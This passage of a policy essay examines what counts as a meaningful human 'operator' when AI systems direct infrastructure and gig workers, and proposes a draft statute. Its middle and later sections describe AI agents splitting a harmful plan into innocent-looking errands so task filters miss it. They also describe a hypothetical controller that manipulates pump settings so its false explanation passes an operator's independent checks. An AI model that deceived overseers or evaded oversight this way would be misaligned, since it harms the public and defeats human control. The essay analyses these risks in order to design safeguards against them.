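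The threshold misses small installations that one company controls together. A typical house has perhaps 10 kilowatts of solar panels, far below 100 kilowatts, but 100,000 such houses add up to a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor. If one manufacturer can switch them all off at noon, the grid can lose that much power at once. A limit based on the total capacity that one company can reach would cover this case. The equivalent for pumping stations would be a limit on how many one foreign desk may control.

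## What if the human only carries out the machine's instructions?

A law that requires the operator to be on site, with a hand on the control, rules out an operator at a desk abroad. But it still allows a licensed technician to stand at the valve and turn it while an AI system decides which valve to turn and how far, and sends the instructions through an earpiece. Part 53 of the NRC's rules leaves a similar gap, because it reserves a reactor's controls for licensed people but lets outside signals set the output. Engineering law is stricter, because an engineer in responsible charge must have made the design decisions.

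### Work orders, headsets and errands

AI direction can be loose or tight. Under loose direction, a work order might tell a technician to replace the seal on pump 3 by Friday. The technician knows what the job is for, plans the steps and has several days to object, so it matters little whether a manager or an AI system wrote the order.

Warehouses have used headsets for decades to direct workers one step at a time. A computer voice tells the worker which shelf to go to and how many boxes to take, and the worker reads a number off the shelf to confirm the location. That check catches a worker who has gone to the wrong shelf, but not a wrong instruction. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI systems to go further by watching many workers through sensors, coordinating them on complicated projects and changing the plan as they work.

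An AI agent posts an errand on an online market, a worker does it and sends proof, and the agent pays. The worker may never have met the customer or anyone else on the job, and learns only what the posting contains.

### How much work have AI agents commissioned?

The best-known of these markets is RentAHuman. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). An AI agent can search the profiles, post a task with a budget and choose a worker. The site holds the payment until the customer approves proof that the work was done. In early December RentAHuman's front page advertised more than 787,000 profiles under the slogan "Give your AI a body", but it gave no count of finished tasks.

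Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 postings visible on the site on 20 February. They offered 12,049 places, or one for every 45 of the 539,000 people then registered. Customers had filled under 3% of the places. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled, so the customers had apparently closed them without formally hiring anyone. One researcher applied for a job by following an Instagram page, as the posting asked, and sending a screenshot. The customer never accepted the application or paid. The Ars Technica reporter also earned nothing in two days.

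It is also unclear how many customers were AI systems. About a third of the postings (99) came through channels built for software, and one account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. But a person can use those channels too, and software can operate the ordinary website. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, humans write some of the requests, and some are nonsense, probably meant to feed the hype. Workers can't easily tell whether a customer is an AI, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 postings as coming from a human, including all 99 that came through the software channels.

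More than nine in ten tasks could be done remotely. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes one of the few physical errands, which was to bring a cold Pepsi to a man called David at the door of a club in Barcelona at 19:30.

These figures come from the site's first two weeks, and nobody appears to have published a later count. They show many willing people but very little completed work, so a utility couldn't have staffed its pumping stations this way in February.

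There is less evidence on whole businesses run by AI. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, while people from a partner company, Andon Labs, restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. The restockers knew about the experiment and had an ordinary employer, so we can learn little from the trial about workers whose pay depends on an AI manager.

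### Forethought's tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, which researches how advanced AI could change the world. They treat AI-directed human labour as the first stage of an "industrial explosion", followed by robot factories that can build more robot factories, and then by machines that build things on a very small scale.

Their estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold multiplies three factors:

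- Workers become about twice as productive. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Firms become about three times as productive, which is roughly the gap between the top firms and the average.
- The number of manual workers doubles, as people whose office work AI has taken over switch to physical jobs.

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to "about 10X". They call their work a rough research note and say that the speed of the change would depend on regulation and how well people adapt. They also accept that workers might lose some freedom in exchange for the gains.

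There are good reasons to expect a smaller gain. Firms are productive partly because they employ productive people, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the advantage twice. Doubling a waterworks' technicians doesn't double its output if the pumps, vans and pipes stay the same. The studies cited for the second factor imply values from 1.7 to 3.7. The total gain is about 2.6 times (1.5 × 1.7) with the low figures and no extra workers, and about 15 times with the high figures and twice the workers.

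Even the lowest figure would give an employer a strong incentive, and much of the gain depends on workers promptly doing what the system recommends. A technician who stops to ask why is less productive by that measure, so the employer has a financial reason to discourage questions.

### Harmless steps

An AI that directs people one step at a time can also divide a job so that none of them knows what it is. In Krook's example of a terrorist attack on a sporting event, an AI agent pays one person to buy a backpack, another to rent storage space and another to buy tickets. Each errand is legal, and a person who did only one would have no reason to suspect anything. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a fraud divided in a similar way. One worker creates verified accounts and another uses them in professional dealings, and neither knows that the other exists.

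Screening each task separately won't catch this. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules for spotting things like requests to create accounts or move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings, with one false alarm. They work well against people who openly ask for something dishonest, but every errand in Krook's example would pass.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, concludes that task filters have to evaluate combinations of steps that look harmless individually. The number of combinations grows quickly. Forty instructions contain 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A computer can check that many if it has all forty instructions and a good model of their combined effects. But a market has only the tasks posted on its own site, and an agent could spread a job across several markets.

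AI direction can remove the person who knows what the work is for. Field crews at utilities have long closed valves on instructions from a control room without knowing everything else that was going on, but somebody in the control room knew the purpose, and the crew could call that person and an investigator could question them afterwards.

### Two valves and a hospital

Suppose the invented utility supplies a hospital through a northern and a southern main, either of which can meet its needs alone. The hospital also has a tank that holds four hours' supply.

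At ten in the morning, a water utility's AI system tells a technician through an earpiece to close the valve on the northern main for a leak repair. The technician checks the valve's number and closes it. Across town, a colleague is closing the southern main so that somebody can replace a meter. Both jobs are routine, but with both mains closed, a hospital's water tank is empty by two in the afternoon.

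Two scheduling programs that don't share their plans could cut off the hospital by accident, and the technician couldn't tell this apart from an AI system doing it on purpose.

Of the five questions for a definition, the technician does worst on the one about information. An independent pressure gauge at the valve would help against many bad instructions but might not help here, because the pressure could be normal until the technician closed the valve. A map of every closed valve would show the problem, unless the controller drew the map and got it wrong.

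The two technicians would also discover it if they spoke by phone. But neither has any reason to call, and if they worked through a market, they might not have each other's number.

### Rules on managing people by algorithm

The most detailed law on taking orders from software is the EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024), which has a chapter on algorithmic management. It covers people who work through apps, about 43 million in the EU according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

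Under Article 10, a platform must have enough staff to oversee its automated systems, and must evaluate their effects on workers at least every two years. The overseers need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. Article 14 of the AI Act contains no such protection, although an overseer who fears for their job is unlikely to press the stop button. Only a human may suspend or end a worker's account. Workers can also contest significant decisions and ask for a human to review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

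All but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for putting the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The four are Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Simet and Bacciarelli count eight countries, including Germany, that have not even published a draft. Germany's upper house of parliament asked the government for a bill in September (Eurofound, 2026, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*).

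Authorities can act without the new rules in some cases. In August the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The fine is a far heavier consequence for Uber than the 2023 outcome in Amsterdam, where the drivers won a right to information.

The directive would do little for the technician. A utility that employs its own staff is not a platform, so the directive would not cover most of its workers. A market like RentAHuman might argue that it runs no automated management of its own, because its customers' AI agents choose and judge the workers. Where the directive does apply, it governs decisions about workers. It would require a human to decide whether to suspend the technician for refusing to close the valve, but it would not require a human to decide whether the valve should be closed.

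### The right to refuse

Workers in many countries already have the right to refuse some instructions. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work, employers may not penalise workers who leave an area because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193. The news agency UNB reports that it gives platform workers a similar right to walk away from imminent danger to their life or health without retaliation. According to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), the convention covers the self-employed as well as employees. It binds only the countries that ratify it.

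These rights protect the worker's own body, but the technician at the northern main is in no danger. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 is wider, and bars an employer from punishing a worker for taking appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from a danger that the worker reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. Those other persons could include hospital patients, but the tank will last four hours and the technician has no evidence of any danger, so they have no basis for a reasonable belief.

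The power grid has the opposite rule. NERC's standards require a company that runs transmission lines to obey an operating instruction from the bodies that coordinate the grid, unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. This makes sense in an emergency, when a debate could cause a blackout. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from "operating personnel", so a message sent directly by an AI system probably isn't one, and the company wouldn't have to obey it. The same message becomes an operating instruction if a certified operator passes it on, even without thinking about it.

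### Duties of independent judgment

People in some professions must judge an order before carrying it out. US drug regulations make doctors responsible for prescribing controlled drugs properly, but put a "corresponding responsibility" on the pharmacist who fills the prescription. A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription breaks the law, even if a doctor signed it. The international convention on ship safety forbids owners to stop a ship's master from making any decision that is necessary for safety in the master's professional judgment.

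Both people have the means to use their judgment. The pharmacist knows the drug, can check the patient's other prescriptions and call the doctor. The master can see the weather. Imposing the same duty on the technician without giving them any information would only make it easier to blame them afterwards.

Overriding a machine can also be worse than obeying it. In 2002 two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. An on-board warning system instructed one crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and the two collided, killing 71 people. International rules now require pilots to follow the warning system even if a controller says otherwise. That system does one narrow job, which engineers have tested thoroughly, and it works in seconds.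 A general AI system that directs maintenance crews has neither advantage, but a law that always rewarded refusal would encourage the wrong choice in cases like Überlingen.

### Who is guilty when the worker doesn't know?

English criminal law has long used the doctrine of the innocent agent for people who unknowingly carry out someone else's crime. Krook explains it with *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder although he hadn't given the child the apple, and his wife was not convicted because she didn't know about the poison.

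The doctrine works if there is a guilty person behind the innocent one. If somebody tells an AI agent to rob a bank and it hires a driver who suspects nothing, the customer is guilty and the driver is not. But suppose the customer asks only for profit, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme by itself. According to Krook, the customer and the developer didn't intend a crime, the AI system has no legal personality, and the people it hired are liable only if they knew, so there may be nobody to convict.

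This gap exists for crimes that require intent, but a utility is easier to prosecute than an anonymous customer. In Britain, an employer commits an offence if it exposes the public to risks that it could reasonably have prevented, whether or not it meant any harm. A prosecutor could argue that a utility committed this offence if it let software close both mains to a hospital with no check against closing them together.

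The law discourages a technician from asking what a job is for, because ignorance is a defence and the answer may make them liable. Krook notes that deliberately avoiding questions can count as guilty knowledge, which weakens this incentive, but deliberate avoidance is hard to prove against someone who has done a single errand. He proposes strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent, for both customers and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge. That would give workers a reason to ask, but it would also expose people who earn about $25 for a task, the typical price on RentAHuman, to punishment for a plan they never saw.

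### The nearest human takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system similarly absorbs the blame, despite having little control over what happened.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because of a light in the control room, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the early blame fell on them.

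In a more recent example, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself.

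The technician is even more exposed to blame than either, because the log will record who closed the northern main and when. The innocent agent doctrine would probably prevent a conviction for a serious crime, but an employer could still dismiss the technician, and a newspaper could still print their name. The utility also benefits if the official cause is human error, because it can retrain one employee and leave the software unchanged.

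### How often do people refuse?

Directed workers can arguably still act as a safeguard, because they can smell gas, recognise a hospital on a map, complain to each other and refuse to continue. An AI system that depends on thousands of them has to avoid alarming any of them. Robots would not offer this protection, which is a reason to value having a human carry out the instructions, even a badly informed one.

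Whether people refuse instructions depends heavily on the conditions. Nobody seems to have measured how often workers reject an AI manager's instructions in a real workplace, so the best evidence comes from older experiments and from gig work.

The closest match to a person taking instructions through an earpiece is a 1966 hospital experiment. Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger phone nurses, claim to be a doctor, and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 were ready to give it before an observer stopped them. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. The studies differed in other ways, but they suggest that knowledge and conversation matter much more than having a human there.

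Distance from the person giving orders also makes it easier to disobey. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, 26 of 40 people obeyed instructions to give what they thought were severe electric shocks. When the instructions came by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed fully. Some pretended to comply while giving weaker shocks, but a worker whose headset has a camera couldn't hide disobedience that way.

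People may be less wary of machines. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) filled a building with artificial smoke and had a robot guide 26 people to an exit. All 26 followed it, although half had just watched the same robot perform badly. A few minutes in apparent danger is a poor model for a job that lasts years, where workers would learn how often the system was wrong.

On RentAHuman, one posting offered $60 for help with one-time login codes, which Mehta and Deshkumar classed as an attempt to get around security checks. It drew 79 applications, compared with 29 for a typical posting. The applicants might not have gone on to do the work, and the pay was above average, but suspicion clearly didn't deter everyone. A customer who needs only one worker can succeed even if most people refuse.

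Refusing an order is also riskier when the system that gives it rates the worker. Simet and Bacciarelli describe research by Human Rights Watch across a dozen countries, in which drivers said they had taken unsafe rides because they feared lower ratings and losing their accounts. These drivers knew about the danger and faced it themselves. A technician with a vague doubt about somebody else's water supply has less reason to refuse, and would run the same risk by refusing if the utility rated its staff that way.

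The Platform Work Directive does support one of the conditions that seemed to help the nurses, by requiring platforms to give workers a private channel to communicate with each other. The two technicians could use it to discover that they had closed both of the hospital's mains, if one of them thought to mention closing the first.

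## Could one statute close all three loopholes?

When two technicians shut both of a hospital's mains, no law made anyone responsible for knowing that both were shut. A better definition of "operator" could require someone to have that responsibility. It could also exclude the engineer who approves settings without reading them and the staff at a foreign desk who control nothing.

Before drafting the definition, a legislator has to decide what purpose the human operator serves. Crootof and colleagues point out that different roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, someone who explains decisions needs to understand the machine but not control it, and someone who is there to take the blame only has to be present. For infrastructure, where the main purposes are safety and accountability, the operator needs both power over the result and responsibility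 for it.

### A draft definition

The draft below is invented, like the water utility, but most of its parts have precedents in the rules for engineers, reactors, vehicles and platform work. It applies to hazardous commands, meaning those that, alone or combined with commands already in force, could cause serious harm before anyone could reverse them. The controller may make all other changes by itself.

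An operator is a human being who works under these conditions:

1. Licence: the regulator has examined the person on this equipment, licensed them by name and retested them within the past year.
2. Location: the person works at the site. They may work elsewhere in the same country if somebody who can run the equipment by hand is able to reach it before the automatic fallback becomes unsafe.
3. Control: no hazardous command takes effect, whether a machine or a worker carries it out, until the person has authorised it through a channel that the automated system cannot use.
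4. Information: the person can check the command against measurements that the automated system neither produces nor can alter.
5. Workload: the person has no more sites, and no more hazardous commands per shift, than the regulator allows.
6. Judgment: the person must refuse any hazardous command that they have not checked or do not believe to be safe. The employer may not penalise a refusal made in good faith.
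7. No nominees: nobody may lend out their licence or credentials, or approve commands unread, and no employer may arrange for this.
8. Liability: the firm is liable for any breach of these conditions. The person is liable for breaking them knowingly or through gross negligence, but not for harm that they lacked the power, information or time to prevent.

If the utility assigns one person too many stations, that person no longer counts as an operator. The utility is then running its pumps without an operator, and an inspector can act on that before anything bursts.

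### The person and the place

The general licence for some new reactors comes with the job, so the employer in effect chooses who is qualified. The draft takes that choice away from the employer. A licence in one person's name also helps an inspector find out which person was operating station 12 at three in the morning, rather than only that the control room was responsible.

The location condition keeps the operator and the records within the courts' jurisdiction, and somebody close enough to operate the valves. Assistants abroad could still acknowledge alarms and give advice. Under the rules on free movement of services, an EU member state would need to justify excluding control rooms elsewhere in the EU, so it might have to accept them.

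### Commands, readings and workload

The control condition makes the operator what Baum and Laux call a gate, meaning that the valve stays where it is if she does nothing. The channel has to be separate because a faulty controller could otherwise send the approval itself. On a large valve, the channel could be a key switch wired directly to the motor, so that the controller can request a closure but can't turn the key.

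Someone also has to decide which commands are hazardous. The controller's supplier would have a commercial reason to list as few as possible. The regulator could instead approve a list of equipment, such as every valve on a main that feeds a hospital, and treat any command to close a listed valve as hazardous. This is cruder than calculating each command's effect, and the operator would get some unnecessary requests. But the list would have covered both of the hospital's valves, and an operator with a board showing which listed valves were shut would have seen the conflict.

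Independent readings are of limited use to people who don't know what the automation is doing. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Crootof and colleagues report that investigators found a design flaw in an automated flight-control system that the pilots' training materials didn't adequately explain. Boeing had considered adding a warning light that would have alerted pilots to the system's existence, but decided against it.

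A regulator could use tests to set the numbers in the workload condition. Suppose tests with planted errors show that an operator needs ten minutes to check a hazardous command properly, and the regulator reserves half of each eight-hour shift for watching the stations. That leaves time to check 24 hazardous commands a shift, or 72 a day. The utility's forty stations produce 11,520 settings a day, so one operator per shift is enough only if no more than one setting in 160 is hazardous.

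Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that would be fully automated except for a human rubber stamp. One of his examples is border control, where EU guards have on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. He proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation:

- how much time the person has
- how well qualified they are
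- how much liability they carry if something fails
- how much support they get
- whether they have to adapt to the system or the system suits them
- whether they have all the relevant information
- whether they have the authority to change the decision and regularly use it.

Most of these are matters of degree, which suits a court judging a case afterward. But a utility needs to know in advance how many people to hire, so the draft requires a number. The draft also departs from Wagner on authority. He thinks an operator who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has too little authority, but an operator with enough authority would also rarely disagree with an accurate machine, so planted errors are a better test.

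The draft doesn't require support for the operator or a system fitted to the person using it. US railway rules show how detailed such requirements can become. According to Crootof and colleagues, designers of automatic train control must keep the driver actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, put displays close to the controls that affect them and use no more than seven colours. Rules like these belong in regulations that an agency can update as equipment changes.

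### Refusal, nominees and blame

A right to refuse does little for people who can be punished for using it. Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm's risk score when they prescribe controlled drugs. The company that makes the algorithm insists that the score does not replace the doctor's judgment, but Crootof and colleagues point out that a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing. A pump operator would face the same problem if they could be fired for refusing a command, so the draft protects any refusal made in good faith, even a mistaken one.

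That protection makes it harder to deal with someone who refuses almost everything. The utility should be able to retrain such a person or move them to other work, and the regulator would have to distinguish these measures from punishment.

The ban on nominees covers a retired engineer who lets the utility use her name for a monthly fee, and also one who sits in the control room and approves every command without reading it. As with responsible charge in engineering, approving an unread command would be an offence even if the command turned out to be safe.

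Liability is the hardest condition to balance. Wagner treats heavy liability on the operator as a sign that the firm keeps a human there to take the blame, and argues that people with little power should not carry much liability. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also warns against scapegoating people for failures that are often outside their control. But an operator who could never be liable would have less reason to turn down a paid job as a nominee.

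European aviation has a workable compromise called "just culture", which Wagner quotes from a 2014 EU regulation. Frontline staff are not punished for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but the authorities do not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. The draft applies this rule to the operator and puts the remaining liability on the firm. Britain has already made a similar shift for self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in charge from criminal liability for how the car drives and makes the manufacturer or software developer liable instead, according to a policy brief by the European think tank interface.

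### The utility's three arrangements under the draft

| Arrangement | Conditions it breaks | What the utility would have to change | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer approves 288 settings a day from each pump | Information, workload, judgment, no nominees | Send her only hazardous commands and give her separate gauges | A convincing but false explanation |
| One person abroad watches forty stations | Location, control, probably licence and workload | Move the desk home, route hazardous commands through it and keep staff near the pumps | Software updates from a supplier abroad |
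| A technician turns valves on instructions from an earpiece | Licence, information, judgment | Have a licensed operator authorise each hazardous job first | A dangerous job that nobody has listed as hazardous |

The technician could keep the earpiece, but before anyone closed a listed valve, an operator with a view of the network would have to authorise it. The technician would then be carrying out a person's decision.

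Even if the foreign desk moves home, a supplier abroad that can update the controller over the internet can still change how all forty stations behave. To prevent this, the utility would need something like Lithuania's restriction on which companies may have remote access.

Routine commands are another gap. A controller could run forty pumps slightly too hard for a year and wear them all out at about the same time, without sending any command that counted as hazardous. Only somebody who looked at the whole year's data would notice.

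### A good operator with a false explanation

Suppose the controller tells the engineer that a main has burst and asks her to shut off the district. It cites a fall in pressure and compares the pattern to a burst in March. She checks an independent gauge, and the pressure is low. She shuts the valve and several thousand homes lose their water, but no main has burst. The pressure fell because the controller had slowed the pumps that feed the district, a routine change that needed no approval.

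She has met every condition in the draft. She is licensed and on site, she had ten minutes, she used a gauge that the controller couldn't alter, and she reached her own conclusion. Independent sensors protect her from false readings, but the controller had caused an accurate reading that was consistent with a false explanation.

Philosophy has a clearer account of what went wrong. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being present, or even being able to affect the outcome, is not enough for meaningful human control. They were writing mainly about weapons, where diplomats and campaigners had agreed on the phrase without a detailed theory of what it meant, and they set two necessary conditions for such control.

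The first is tracking, which requires the whole system, including people and machines, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a pump controller could learn to predict demand from the calendar and leave a town short of water when a heatwave fell on a public holiday.

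The engineer's decision fails the same test, because she would have shut the valve whether or not a main had burst.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designed or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system without such a person to somebody who has been manipulated or brainwashed into acting on someone else's reasons. The engineer is in a similar position, although she is a competent professional and her mind is unimpaired.

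A regulator can partly test for tracking by giving operators the same explanation in cases where the facts differ and checking whether their decisions change. But a controller more persuasive than the testers could still mislead an operator who had passed the test. The testers would probably need another AI system to write the false explanations.

The utility could also have a second operator look at the independent readings and decide what they show before reading the controller's explanation. In this case, that operator would see low pressure and slow pumps, and might ask why the pumps were slow. For the most damaging commands, the utility could wait until somebody had seen water in the street, but if the burst were real, the street would flood in the meantime.

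### Slower, more expensive and sometimes more dangerous

Waiting for a person can itself be dangerous. Wagner cites research on self-driving cars in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to control the car adequately. A pressure surge travels through an iron pipe at roughly a kilometre a second, so it would reach the end of a ten-kilometre main before most people understood the alarm.

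The statute needs to exempt protective devices, such as relief valves and circuit breakers, from the approval requirement. The exemption should cover only simple devices that have fixed triggers and are separate from the controller. If the controller could skip approval whenever it detected an emergency, the operator's authority would depend on the controller's description of events.

Crootof and colleagues warn that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds". The person slows the machine down and their biases make its results less consistent, while the machine works too fast for them to make an informed decision. Manual control can add to the danger, as it did in the 2017 collision of the US destroyer John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode, not knowing that this removed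 safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. A utility should make sure its pressure limits still apply when an operator takes over by hand.

The cost per customer depends heavily on the size of the utility. Keeping one position filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time people once holidays and sickness are included. If each costs $100,000 a year, the total is $500,000, which is $2.50 per customer at a utility with 200,000 customers and $250 at one with 2,000. Small utilities would have to share a control room, which the draft allows within the limits on location and workload.

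Operators may also lose the skills that the law assumes they have. As automation takes over routine work, people get less practice but must still handle the unusual situations that demand the most skill. The draft could make this worse, because someone who checks 24 requests a shift will become good at checking requests but may never run a station. An annual test would reveal the loss without preventing it. The utility could have somebody run one station by hand for part of every shift, so each of the forty would get a turn about once a fortnight. The pumps would probably use a little more electricity during those hours, and the utility would need extra staff if this took up the operator's checking time.

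### How a treaty stopped requiring a driver

Later amendments can undo even a good definition. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. Since 2016 it has accepted driver-assistance systems that the driver can override or switch off, or that meet international technical rules, and a later amendment, Article 34bis, went much further.

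Eight governments, including those of France, Sweden and Russia, proposed the text in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the negotiations. Under the new article, the old requirement is "deemed to be satisfied" while an automated driving system is in use. The system must perform all the real-time tasks of driving, including steering, watching the road, responding to events and signalling.

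"Deeming" is a legal technique for treating something as true whether or not it is. Article 34bis keeps the treaty's old requirement for a driver and treats a car without one as complying with it, without making the software or anybody else the driver. The car must meet the technical rules that apply in the country where it is driving and that country's laws on operating such vehicles. The article has effect only within that country, so no government has to admit driverless cars because its neighbour does.

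The UK government (2021) told Parliament in a memorandum that the amendment was deposited at the UN in New York on 14 January 2021. Under the convention's procedure, governments then had a year to object, and silence counted as consent unless a third of them objected. The article took effect on 14 July 2022, the date of the consolidated text on Overheid.nl (2022), a Dutch government website.

International rules for the vehicles themselves followed on 24 June 2026, when a UNECE forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run audited safety processes, carry out credible tests, show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and monitor it in service, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).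 ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reports that ninety existing vehicle regulations were changed to fit the new rules. It says the new regulation takes effect in late July 2026, whereas The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

In Article 34bis, the governments at least admitted that nobody was driving, and they made the exception conditional on other rules. They could instead have called a passenger who pressed "start" the driver, which would have created another nominal operator.

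But a legislature could do the same for water in one sentence, by saying that a pumping station satisfies the operator requirement while it uses an automated control system that meets national technical standards. The eight conditions would remain in the statute but would not apply to an automated station.

A statute can make this harder by barring ministers and regulators from waiving the definition, so that only parliament could. It could also require published evidence for any waiver and make the waiver expire after a few years. A later parliament could still repeal these protections.

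If driverless cars turn out to kill far fewer people, requiring a driver would lead to more deaths, so the law should not require one. This argument is weaker for power and water if one purpose of the law is to keep AI systems dependent on people, as in Cotra's argument. Evidence that each automated station is safer than a staffed one would not show what a country loses when nobody is left who can run any of them.

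### Limits on the machine instead

The new UN regulation sets requirements for the vehicle and its maker instead of the person at the wheel. A legislator could treat infrastructure the same way by restricting what an AI system may control and leaving the staffing to the firm. Crootof and colleagues accept that making a human effective may take more regulation than it is worth. They suggest risk assessments, performance standards and audits as possible substitutes. Green's critique of human oversight policies supports a similar approach.

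For the hospital, the obvious limit is an interlock, a device that prevents the northern valve from closing while the southern one is shut. It works at any hour, and no explanation can override it. An inspector can test it by trying to close both valves. Other limits could cap the pressure or block the controller's access to the protective devices. Limiting the number of stations per controller would help even with faults that nobody had predicted. If four independent controllers ran ten stations each, a fault in one would affect only a quarter of the stations.

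Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account gives this view some support. On this account, a system can track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, so a controller within well-chosen limits could be under meaningful human control with no operator watching. Having an engineer approve 288 settings a day from each pump would not be enough to establish such control.

Limits also have weaknesses. Somebody has to foresee the danger, and somebody must be able to lift the limit when it does harm. If the southern main burst while the interlock was holding the northern valve open, a crew might need to shut both for an hour after sending water tankers to the hospital. A limit on electronic commands also does not stop a technician with an earpiece from closing the valve with a handwheel. Rules about people are still necessary there, because the AI system can get a person to do what its own connections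 do not allow.

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, went against his orders and treated the report as probably a false alarm, and he was right. The system could not launch a counterattack by itself, but that limit on the machine would have protected nobody if the people receiving its reports had simply acted on them. This is only one case, and a different officer might have believed the report.

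The draft's control condition combines the two approaches. The key switch limits what the controller can do, but only if the operator sometimes declines to turn the key. If a utility can't afford everything at once, it should start with interlocks and pressure limits, because they don't depend on anyone's attention and they leave fewer decisions for a person. If they removed half of the 72 hazardous commands a day, the operator would have twenty minutes for each of the rest.
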